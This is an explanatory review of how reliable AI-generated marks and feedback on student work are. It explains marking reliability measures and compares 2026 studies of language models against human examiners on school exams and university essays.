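# How reliable AI-generated grades and feedback on student work are, and how teachers can keep the decision

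## How student work is marked and how markers are compared

General-purpose language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a student's essay or exam answer, propose a mark and write comments. Teachers in schools and universities have begun to use them for this, as have students who want to know what mark a draft might earn. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI alone to determine a student's mark, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator. How far anyone can rely on AI-generated marks and comments depends partly on what marking involves and how well human markers do it.

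Marking can produce a mark, feedback, or both. A mark, or grade, places the work on a scale, such as 64 out of 100 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Feedback tells the student what is good or weak in the work and what to do about it. A teacher may write a page of comments on a draft without giving it a mark, while a candidate in a public exam may get only a mark. A mark can be too high or too low by a measurable amount, while feedback can give false encouragement or be true but of no use to the student.

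Teachers also distinguish formative from summative assessment. Formative assessment, such as a weekly essay or a practice paper, helps a student improve while there is still time. Summative assessment records an official result, such as an exam grade or a mark that counts towards a degree. One essay can serve both purposes, but an error matters more in a summative mark. A practice essay marked five marks too low may upset a student briefly, but the same error can change the class of a British degree, where 70 and above is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second and 40 to 49 a Third.

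### Rubrics, mark schemes and second marking

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a description of the work that belongs at each level. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short version of the rubric that Cambridge examiners use for psychology. A First needs "excellent range and command of material" and original critical analysis, while a lower second shows reasonable competence but may have gaps. The examiner considers seven criteria, including argument, originality and use of sources, and gives one mark. A marker using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, while one using a holistic rubric makes a single overall judgement.

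A mark scheme is written for a particular question. For a short factual answer, it can list nearly everything that earns credit, so the marker has little to decide. For essays, *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) points out that nobody can write down in advance all the good answers to an open question, and that the examiner has to use professional judgement. A stricter scheme makes markers agree more closely, but it can also deny high marks to a good answer that its writers did not foresee.

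Because markers' judgements vary, institutions often ask for a second opinion. In double marking, two people mark the same script independently, and the final mark combines theirs. *How is my work marked?*, a University of York handbook page for undergraduates, describes double marking for third-year literature surveys. Two members of staff mark each survey without seeing each other's marks or comments, then discuss and agree a mark. They must add an explanation if their marks differ by 10% or more across a degree-class boundary, or if one passes the work and the other fails it.

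*Double marking* often means that the second marker can see the first grade, rather than marking blind, according to *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments*. This probably explains much of the agreement that departments see between markers. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), published by SEDA, a British association for university teaching staff, acknowledges that second markers in everyday practice often stay closer to the first grade than research would predict. It notes that the markers in the research worked blind and did not confer.

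Moderation checks the standard of marking and does not require a second mark for every script. On some York modules, the second marker reviews the first marker's standards and either lets the grades stand or asks for the whole module to be second-marked. Other checks come earlier. The University of Surrey (2020) advises markers to mark a few answers before an initial meeting, discuss where and why they gave marks, and keep example answers at hand as fixed points of comparison. In the exam boards' version, called standardisation, they brief examiners on an agreed mark scheme and then monitor them. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes one way to monitor examiners, in which senior examiners agree on a definitive mark for certain answers and place these "seeds" in an examiner's pile, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner does not know which answers are seeds.

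### What happens when a model marks

Corsi and colleagues studied psychology assignments from three British universities. They began each prompt, the written instructions for the model, by telling the model to act as an experienced examiner at the relevant university and mark the submission on the 0–100 scale. Depending on the version, they then added the rubric or a short list of grade boundaries, the proportion of earlier work in each degree class, and advice on method, such as choosing a class first and then a mark within it. They also specified the form of the answer and attached the student's work. They sent each assignment in a fresh request, so the model had no memory of the previous one.

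Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, wrote a fuller prompt for stories by American schoolchildren. It had seven parts:

1. what the score is meant to show about the student;
2. the source text and the writing task the student received;
3. the rubric, with scores from 0 to 4;
4. how evidence in the story should lead to a score;
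5. five example responses, one at each score, with the reasons for each;
6. the form of the output;
7. the response to score.

The model processes all this text and then produces its answer piece by piece, each time computing which word or fragment is likely to come next. The mark and any comments are part of that answer, so they depend on what the instruction requests. Corsi and colleagues asked for a mark, a confidence rating and a set of probabilities over the possible marks, but no comments. Xiong and colleagues required a rationale with every score. A teacher who wants feedback for the student has to ask for that too. Williamson cautions that the reasoning steps in a model's output need not match the process that led to its answer, so a rationale can't be relied on to show how the model produced the mark.

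Software has scored essays for sixty years, but the earlier systems worked differently from large language models. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page described in 1966. People first marked a set of essays. The program counted surface features of each one, such as words, sentence length and punctuation, and a statistical procedure found the weights that best reproduced the human scores. The program then applied those weights to new essays. Later systems such as *e-rater* measured many more features of vocabulary and grammar but still learned from marked examples. They agreed well with human markers on the kinds of task they had learned from, but often performed poorly on others.

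A prompted general-purpose model doesn't need a stock of marked essays, so a teacher can give it a new question in the morning and have marks by the afternoon. But anyone who built a classical engine necessarily had human marks to test it against. Williamson lists other advantages that a generative model doesn't guarantee: experts can trace exactly how a classical engine reached a score, its designers choose which features count, and the same answer always gets the same score. However, a classical engine may learn the prejudices of the people whose marks it copies, while a prompted model can bring in biases from the rest of its training text.

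Xiong and colleagues gave the model a few marked examples in part five of their prompt, which puts their method between the two approaches. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. Corsi and colleagues deliberately gave no examples. In their view, examples turn a general model back into a locally trained scoring system, and good results then reflect the examples as much as the model's own ability to judge.

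### How far human markers disagree

Most studies judge a model by how close its marks are to a human's, but human markers disagree with each other. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1912 study in which Starch and Elliott gave copies of a single English paper to 142 teachers, whose marks ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. In a 1969 study for Britain's National Union of Students, five markers read essays by 50 candidates, and the marks for a given script differed by 19 points on average. Experienced examiners also disagree. Brooks describes a study in which Newstead and Dennis asked 14 psychology examiners, all of whom also examined for other universities, to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One essay received 85 from one examiner, an excellent First, and 50 from another, on the border of a Third.

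Studies with many scripts usually report a correlation, which is 1 when two markers' marks rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Dracup (1997), reviewed by Meadows and Billington, found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units of a British psychology degree. The correlations varied more in optional units, which had fewer students, and some were not statistically significant. When Dracup averaged each student's marks across all units, the correlation was 0.93. Errors on single pieces of work partly cancel out over a degree, so the degree class was much more reliable than any one mark.

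Laming (1990) was less reassured by two years of blind marking by pairs of examiners at an unnamed university. The correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from only 0.13 to 0.37 in the next. Laming concluded that the second year's marks were too imprecise to support the degree classes awarded. Corsi and colleagues take 0.47 to 0.93 as the range for human markers, which fairly summarises Dracup's compulsory units and Laming's better year but omits his worse year.

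They also call these figures a ceiling for a machine, which is a little too strong, because a model could in principle agree with a teacher better than a colleague does. Classical test theory treats each mark as a true score plus random error. If two equally good markers correlate at 0.64, a perfect marker, who always found the true score, would correlate with either of them at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because it would also have to predict the teacher's random error.

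Markers disagree much less when the question leaves less room for disagreement. When examiners re-marked papers from the late 1970s for A-levels, the school-leaving exams taken at about 18, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 in pure mathematics and at 0.73 for the first English paper of 1976. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports more recent estimates from Ofqual that show a similar gap. By these estimates, a history paper has about a 62% chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners would give, while a physics paper has a more than 85% chance. Training and a short scale help markers agree on writing as well. The two trained raters who scored each story in Xiong and colleagues' data from 0 to 4 gave the same score about 91% of the time.

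Some of the variation in marks has little to do with the work. Markers give an average essay a lower mark after a run of good essays than after a run of poor ones, and Hughes and Keeling found in the 1980s that neither warnings nor model essays removed the effect. Individual markers can also be inconsistent over time. At California State University, readers who scored the same two essays again a year later, on a six-point scale, repeated their original score in only 20% of cases.

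Other disagreement between markers may be worth keeping. In 1949 Wiseman had teams of four mark children's compositions independently and added up their marks. He wanted markers who were consistent with themselves but not with one another, because he thought different readers see different merits in a complex piece of writing. Cox objected in 1967 that combining marks was merely a way to get the same number every time. Pilliner answered that this would be true only if the markers had almost no common view of the compositions. If they share some view of what is good, adding markers gives that shared view more weight in the total, which is then more informative about the composition than any single mark.

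### Measuring agreement

When a teacher and a second marker, human or machine, mark the same scripts, *exact agreement* is the share of scripts to which they give the same mark. *Adjacent agreement* also counts scripts where their marks differ slightly, by up to one mark on a short scale or, in Corsi and colleagues' study, by up to three marks out of 100. Both measures are simple to understand, but they are easy to inflate. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) notes that if most essays in a class deserve the same score, a program can reach 60% agreement by giving every essay that score.

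*Correlation* has the opposite weakness because it does not show whether one marker is always harsher than the other. Pearson's version measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely they put the scripts in the same order. Agreement and correlation can give very different results. Meadows and Billington cite a demonstration by Stemler in which two judges agreed on 96% of cases but had a correlation of only 0.39.

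*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two marks, regardless of which is higher. *Root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight. *Signed bias* is the average of the second marker's mark minus the teacher's. It is negative if the second marker is harsher than the teacher and positive if they are more lenient, and it can be zero when large errors in both directions cancel.

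The commonest measure in research on essay scoring is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK). It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average squared difference}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

The bottom figure is the average squared difference across every possible pairing of a mark from the teacher with a mark from the second marker, whether or not both marks are for the same script. Squaring makes a two-mark gap count four times as much as a one-mark gap. A QWK of 1 means identical marks, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

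For example, a teacher might give five scripts marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Three other markers then read the same scripts. The first is harsh and gives every script one mark less than the teacher did. The second compresses the scale, giving the weak scripts higher marks and the strong ones lower marks. The third gives every script a 3.

| Marker | Marks | Exact agreement | Correlation | MAE | Signed bias | QWK |
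|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| Compressed | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 20% | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Same mark for all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 20% | undefined | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

For the harsh marker, each squared difference is 1, so the observed average is 1. Across all 25 possible pairings of the teacher's marks with the harsh marker's, the average squared difference is 5, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For the compressed marker, the two averages are 0.8 and 2.4, which gives a QWK of 0.67. For the third marker, both averages are 2, so QWK is 0. The third marker's correlation is undefined because its marks never vary.

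The ranking of the markers depends on the measure. The compressed marker is the best of the three by MAE, while the harsh marker is the best by correlation and QWK. The compressed marker and the one who gives everybody 3 have the same signed bias. Which marker a school should prefer depends on which errors it can correct. Adding one mark to each of the harsh marker's scripts restores the teacher's marks exactly. The compressed marker gave a 3 to scripts that the teacher marked 2, 3 and 4, and no adjustment to the totals can recover those differences.

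Researchers often describe ranges of QWK in words. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention in which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and 0.8 or more is almost perfect. The harsh marker just reaches the top band despite never giving a script the same mark as the teacher. QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread, because less disagreement is expected by chance when marks are close together. If the teacher's marks had been 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the marker had still given every script one mark less, QWK would have been 0.44, which is only moderate. QWK values from different classes are therefore hard to compare unless the spread of marks is known.

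## Agreement: do models give the marks that teachers give?

Two 2026 studies of recent models found very different levels of agreement with human markers. In one, models marked school exam answers and agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. In the other, models marked university psychology assignments, and their agreement with the human mark ranged from barely substantial at one university to weak at another.

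### School exams and university essays

In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, which are practice versions of the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which ran the mocks. The answers come from 328 questions in English language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics, and about 15% include handwriting. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to return a whole-number mark. The company ran each model at its lowest available reasoning setting, which for all but one meant no intermediate working.

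For each question, Fox and colleagues averaged the model's QWK with each of the two examiners and compared that average with the QWK between the examiners. When combining the questions, they weighted each by its marks, so a six-mark question counted six times as much as a one-mark question.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiner | Examiner with examiner | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
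| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

(The science difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) English had the largest gain but also the least evidence, with 899 answers to only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which makes that model's results look better than they should, but only slightly, because the models differed little from one another. Small, cheap models did about as well as large ones, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120.

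Corsi and colleagues studied 761 psychology assignments that had counted towards degrees at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. They used 153 to choose a prompt for each model and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the other 608.

| University | Assignments tested | Best single model (QWK) | Best average of the three models (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | GPT, 0.61 | 0.62 |
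| Nottingham | 138 | Claude, 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | Claude, 0.33 | 0.35 |

GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. A weighted average of the three models' marks differed from the human mark by 5.2 points out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham and by 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. It fell in the right degree class 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

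### Why the two studies differ

The choice of models probably explains little, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are neighbouring versions and even the small models in the GCSE study gave marks close to the examiners'.

The kind of work matters more. Many of Medly's questions have short answers and a mark scheme that leaves the marker little to decide. One is to find the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. A psychology examiner, by contrast, has only general criteria to apply to an essay of well over a thousand words.

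In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had the same five models mark structured physics questions and essays. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, marked with the official solutions, the models ranked the answers much as human markers did, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. On 771 harder university exam questions, marked without solutions, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.69. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had written all the answers to these structured questions, and Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what to expect with real students. The models also marked 55 scripts, each made up of five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Their rankings of these scripts had almost no relation to the human ones. But the five human markers hardly agreed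 with each other either, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between pairs, so there was almost no consistent human ranking for a model to match.

Length and openness can't be the whole explanation, because Medly's English answers include stories and descriptions, and the best model reached 0.75 on them. These tasks are still more tightly defined than a psychology essay, because each creative-writing answer is marked out of 40, with 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, and the mark scheme describes each level.

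The human marks also differ. Fox and colleagues calculated agreement within each question, where every student had done the same task. Corsi and colleagues pooled all the assignments at each of three universities, and these came from 87 tasks in 50 modules overall. If staff on one module mark more harshly than staff on another, a model given one assignment at a time cannot adjust for the difference, which then counts as disagreement.

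Each assignment also has only one official mark, moderated in the usual way, so there is no figure for how well two psychology lecturers would have agreed on the same essays. Corsi and colleagues have to use a figure from older studies, and they accept that they can't fully separate the models' errors from noise in the human marks. A QWK of 0.35 would be poor if two lecturers at Manchester Metropolitan would have reached 0.8, but unremarkable if they would have reached 0.4.

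The spread of marks may also explain the difference in agreement. Medly chose answers to cover the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK, while Corsi and colleagues used the work that volunteers gave them. But Manchester Metropolitan had the lowest agreement of the three universities despite having the widest spread of marks, so a narrow range can't explain its result.

According to *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a University of Cambridge news release about the project, the Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Metropolitan work was all coursework, and Nottingham supplied a mixture. Agreement was best at Cambridge and worst at Manchester Metropolitan. Coursework itself may explain the difference, but no university contributed enough of both kinds of work to separate the effect of exam conditions from the effect of the university.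 Within Manchester Metropolitan, Corsi and colleagues found that the average size of the error was about the same for essays, research reports, case studies and reflective pieces.

Medly wrote the mock exams, supplied the data, ran the test and stands to gain from a good result. Its figures may still be right, and it has published a subset of the benchmark that others can check. But its questions only imitate official GCSE papers, and the result would be more convincing if an exam board repeated the test on real ones. Corsi and colleagues are academics who declare no competing interests. They have released all the marks, but not the essays, which belong to the students. Their 761 assignments came from only 125 volunteers, about six each, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

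Neither study can show how much each of these differences contributes. The task and the human marks seem to me the most likely causes, since the physics results show how far agreement can fall when both change, even with the same models.

### Better than a second examiner?

Fox and colleagues found that the best models agreed with an examiner more than another examiner did, and they conclude that current models "work as a reliable second marker". That level of agreement is a real achievement, but it is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

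Recall the two equally good examiners who correlate at 0.64, and the perfect marker who correlates with each of them at only 0.80. Those figures arise if, for example, the true marks have a variance of 64 and each examiner's errors a variance of 36. The examiners share only the true marks, so they correlate at 64/100, while the perfect marker's correlation with either of them is

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{64}\times\sqrt{100}} = 0.80.$$

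Any model whose marks have a correlation between 0.64 and 0.80 with the examiners' marks therefore agrees with the examiners more than they agree with each other, but its marking is still imperfect.

To fall in that range, a model's marks must correlate with the true marks at more than 0.80, the level a single examiner achieves. A model just above 0.80 still leaves about 36% of the variation in the true marks unexplained. The claim therefore means that the model is at least as good as a single examiner, who can be quite unreliable.

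On the GCSE work, a perfect marker would score about 0.81 in English, 0.92 in maths and 0.83 in science. These rough ceilings are the square roots of the examiners' agreement, since QWK is close to a correlation when two markers have similar averages and spreads. The best models scored 0.75, 0.86 and 0.74. Their English score was about three-fifths of the way from the examiners' agreement to the ceiling, but their maths score was only about a quarter of the way.

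Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out such ceilings for the case where researchers compare a model with the average of two human scores. An average contains less error than a single score, so the bar set by the two humans' mutual agreement becomes easier still to clear. One of Uto's examples is ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, each scored by two raters from a pool of 26. Averaged over six aspects of writing, the figures are:

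| Comparison on the ELLIPSE essays | QWK |
|---|---|
| One human rater with the other | 0.50 |
| BERT, an older language model trained on scored essays, with the average of the two | 0.54 |
| A marker as accurate as one human rater, with the average of the two | 0.58 |
| A perfect marker, with the average of the two | 0.82 |

BERT's agreement score was higher than the raters' agreement with each other, but BERT was still slightly worse than a single human rater. Fox and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model with each examiner separately. Their comparison can still favour a model whose marks fall between those of a harsh examiner and a lenient one. If one examiner always gives a mark too many and the other a mark too few, they differ by two marks, while a model that gives the true mark differs from each by only one. Because QWK squares these differences, the model's disagreement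 counts for only a quarter as much as the examiners'.

All these calculations assume that the examiners' errors are independent. If both overvalue neat presentation, for example, part of their agreement is shared error. Uto points out that the real ceiling for an ideal marker is then lower than the formula gives. A model that shares the examiners' bias will also appear more accurate than it is.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that a model may make different kinds of errors from an examiner. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a paper on using models as judges, observes that human disagreement contains a good deal of chance, while machine errors tend to be systematic. Suppose an examiner and a model are equally far from the true mark on a typical question. Over a whole exam, the examiner's chance errors partly cancel, as they did when Dracup averaged marks across a psychology degree. If the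 model undervalues the same kind of answer each time, its errors add up. Equal agreement on single questions therefore doesn't guarantee equally accurate grades, and Fox and colleagues report agreement only question by question.

Average error is an even worse basis for claiming that a model is better than a second marker. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models five sample scripts with their marks, the models' marks for the physics essays came within 3.0 to 5.9 marks of the human average, while the human markers differed from one another by 6.8. But the models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. The models had learned roughly what marks physics essays get, and because most of these essays get marks in the sixties, a guess in the sixties is usually close.

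One way to deal with noisy human marks is to estimate how well the model predicts the true mark. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the model's mark and the true mark}}{\text{variance of the true marks}}$$

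The PRMSE is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one that gives everybody the average true mark. Nobody can observe a true mark, but researchers can estimate the two quantities if more than one person has marked the same work. They can then calculate the PRMSE of a second human marker and see whether the model does as well. Corsi and colleagues could not have done this because they had only one official mark per assignment. A department with the same problem could have colleagues double-mark a sample of scripts blind.

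### Marks that crowd towards the middle

All three models in Corsi and colleagues' study marked weak work too high and strong work too low at all three universities. The table shows the average error (the model's mark minus the human's) by the mark the human gave.

| Human mark | Average error of the models |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

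If a model followed the human marks exactly, its marks would rise by one for each extra human mark, and a straight line fitted to them would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT, so two essays that a lecturer placed ten marks apart came out only about three marks apart on average. The models' average mark was about 61. On the line for their combined marks, an essay with 45 from the lecturer (a Third) gets about 56 (a lower second), and an essay with 75 (a First) gets about 64 (an upper second).

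Some of this compression would appear even with a perfect marker. Some essays with very high official marks deserved a little less but were marked generously, and a perfect marker would give them less. In a simple model where each official mark is the true mark plus random error, the slope for a perfect marker equals the correlation between two human markers. The lowest correlation Dracup found for compulsory psychology units would give a slope of 0.47. The models' slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 are well below this, and would be expected only if human marking were as erratic as in Laming's worse year, when correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. Noise in the official marks has therefore probably exaggerated the compression, but is unlikely to have created it.

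Warning the models about the tendency and telling them to use the full scale made none of them more accurate. Averaging the three models' marks didn't correct it either, because the models mostly erred in the same direction.

Corsi and colleagues also tried correcting the models' marks afterwards. The models were harsher than the lecturers by an average of between 0.8 and 4.2 marks, depending on the model and the university. Adding a fixed amount to every mark corrects this. For Claude, adding 3.9 raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. To make the models' marks vary as much as the human ones, they then multiplied each mark's distance from the middle by between 1.4 and 2.1. This raised Claude's QWK further, to 0.49, but increased its average error to 7.6 marks, above the original 7.4.

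This happens because stretching the marks enlarges the mistakes along with the real differences. Suppose three essays deserve 62, 62 and 74, and a model gives them 59, 65 and 66. Doubling every mark's distance from 62 gives 56, 68 and 70. The error on the strongest essay falls from eight marks to four, but the error on each of the other two rises from three to six, so the average error rises from 4.7 to 5.3. QWK can still improve, because the marks are more widely spread. Stretching doesn't change the order of the essays, so if the model has put a good essay below a mediocre one, stretching moves them further apart in the wrong order.

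The models' average error was 3.1 marks lower at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, and compression appears to explain little of that difference. Over half of the Cambridge essays had marks in the 60s, where the models are most accurate, and in its release the University of Cambridge suspects the range of grades as the cause. But Corsi and colleagues calculated that only 0.4 of the 3.1 marks would disappear if both universities had the same mix of degree classes. The rest came from larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on work in the same class. On work with human marks in the 60s, the combined models were out by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and by 2.4 at Cambridge.

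The cause of this remaining difference is unknown. The assignments, the students' writing and the marking conventions all differ between the universities. If the official marks at Manchester Metropolitan are less consistent, the models would look worse there even if they judged the work equally well. For a university that wants to use a model, the size of the difference matters more than its cause. A test at Cambridge would have led Manchester Metropolitan to expect much closer agreement than it would get, even with the same subject, models and prompts.

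Compression also makes it risky to call models harsh or lenient in general. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports higher average marks from AI, whereas Corsi and colleagues found lower ones. These results need not conflict, because the direction of the difference can depend on the class's average mark. On the fitted line for the combined models, AI would mark a class with a human average of 55 three or four marks too high, and a class with an average of 70 about seven marks too low.

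How closely models bunch their marks can depend on whether they are given sample scripts. Without them, the five models that marked the physics essays gave an average of 52, compared with 66 from the humans. The models' marks were also more spread out, partly because Yeadon and colleagues pooled marks from models that differed in severity. With the sample scripts, the average rose to 64 and the marks became more tightly bunched than the humans'. A teacher who supplies examples to correct a model's harshness may therefore get marks that look about right but distinguish less between students.

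### Where the two studies fit among earlier ones

Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared language models with human raters on essays. Most of the agreement figures, whether QWK or correlations, lay between 0.30 and 0.80. QWK ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. Corsi and colleagues' best results for single models, from 0.33 to 0.61, fall in the lower and middle parts of the usual range, and Medly's 0.75 for English falls near the top. The synthesis covers only essays, so the maths and science figures can't be compared with it.

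So neither study is an outlier, but the range is too wide to be much use to a teacher. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, because the studies used different measures and reported them in different ways. Some reported only their best result, which pushes the published figures upwards. One study alone covered much of the range, with QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays.

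Many of the results fall below 0.70, the benchmark that researchers at the testing organisation ETS have preferred for automated scoring. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether agreement is good enough for models to score essays. They noticed that agreement tended to be higher with newer models, with detailed rubrics and sample essays, and on well-known public collections of essays, and lower on small sets of ordinary classroom writing. These are impressions from reading across the studies, which rarely varied one condition at a time.

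The synthesis is also dated, because 32 of its studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. But agreement can be low with newer models too. Corsi and colleagues got 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan with models from 2026.

The larger gap is in writing about the content of a subject, which students did in only seven of the 65 studies. In 55, they were writing to practise or demonstrate their command of a language. A history or biology teacher who looks up the published agreement figures will mostly find results for language essays. Williamson argues that the evidence for AI marking must be specific to the qualification, including its students and question types, and that even then agreement with human marks would not be enough.

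## Consistency: does the same work get the same mark?

A consistent marker gives the same work the same mark again, even when something irrelevant has changed, such as the wording of the instruction or the essay that came before. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) distinguishes consistency, which compares a model with itself, from agreement, which compares it with a human marker. A consistent model can still be wrong every time. If it gave every essay 62, it would be perfectly consistent, but its marks would be useless because they wouldn't separate strong essays from weak ones. Inconsistency does mean that some marks are wrong, since an essay that gets 58 on Monday and 66 on Tuesday can't deserve both.

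### Marking the same work again

A model can give different marks to identical input because it usually chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely piece. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam at least three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model.

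Corsi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and had each of their three models mark 165 of the psychology assignments five times. They measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, here the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between assignments rather than between runs. It is 1 if every assignment gets the same mark on every run. The results were 0.999 for Gemini, 0.998 for Claude and 0.968 for GPT.

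These figures are very high, but GPT put 22 of the 165 assignments in more than one degree class over the five runs. Its marks for the same assignment varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.73, but the models' marks cluster around 61, close to the boundary between a lower and an upper second, so a small change can alter the degree class. Corsi and colleagues also chose the 165 assignments to cover every degree class. As with QWK, a wide range of work raises the figures, so they would probably be lower if the same models marked a set of similar essays.

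That may partly explain why Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, found much less consistency at the same temperature. Two models each graded 180 reports that software engineering graduate students had written on research papers, three times per report. The coefficients between runs were moderate for Grok-4.1-Fast, at 0.67 or more, and below 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b. A teacher can't assume setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's grades repeatable.

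Marking the same work again also tests only the consistency of the marking. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examines students orally on programs they have submitted. When its code-reviewing model re-marked the material from 49 sittings, the coefficient was 0.999. Examining the same student again would involve new questions and answers, so the result could change much more than that figure suggests.

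### Steady marks that match human marks poorly

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 first-year bioscience essays. Most of the team work at Cardiff University, and Times Higher Education reported on their study. The models scored each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined the scores into an overall mark using the original assignment's weights.

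Each model marked 15 of the essays five times, in a new chat each time. For the overall mark, the intraclass correlation was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for the newer GPT-5.1 Instant. Scores on individual criteria were less consistent. GPT-5.1's coefficient was 0.91 for content but only 0.50 for credibility, so half the variation in the credibility scores came from differences between runs. Chance errors on the seven criteria partly cancel out in the total, so the breakdown a student would use to see what to improve is less reliable than the overall mark.

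The models marked consistently, but their marks had little relation to the lecturers'. On the line that Kay and colleagues fitted, an essay that the human marker gave 50 overall gets about 66 from a model, and one given 80 gets about 67. On average, then, the models came close to giving every essay the same mark. They did distinguish between essays, since a coefficient of 0.97 would be impossible otherwise, but mostly not in the way the lecturers did. For single essays, the model's overall mark ranged from 24 marks below the human one to 21 above it.

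Noise in the human marks would flatten the line somewhat, but is unlikely to make it almost level. A student who submits an essay to ChatGPT twice and gets nearly the same mark has learned very little about what mark a lecturer would give.

### The wording of the instruction

Two teachers who use the same model will rarely write the same prompt. To see how much this matters, Corsi and colleagues varied three parts of theirs:

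- **Criteria:** no rubric, a short list of grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Distribution of marks:** nothing, the proportion of earlier work in each degree class, or those proportions with a warning against crowding marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first.

This makes 27 versions, and each model used all of them to mark the 153 assignments set aside for choosing a prompt. The table gives the root mean squared error against the human marks for each model's best and worst versions.

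| Model | Best version | Worst version | What the best version contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.5 | 11.7 | no rubric; class proportions; class first |
| Gemini | 8.6 | 11.9 | no rubric; class proportions; criteria first |
| GPT | 8.8 | 9.5 | short boundaries; proportions and warning; criteria first |

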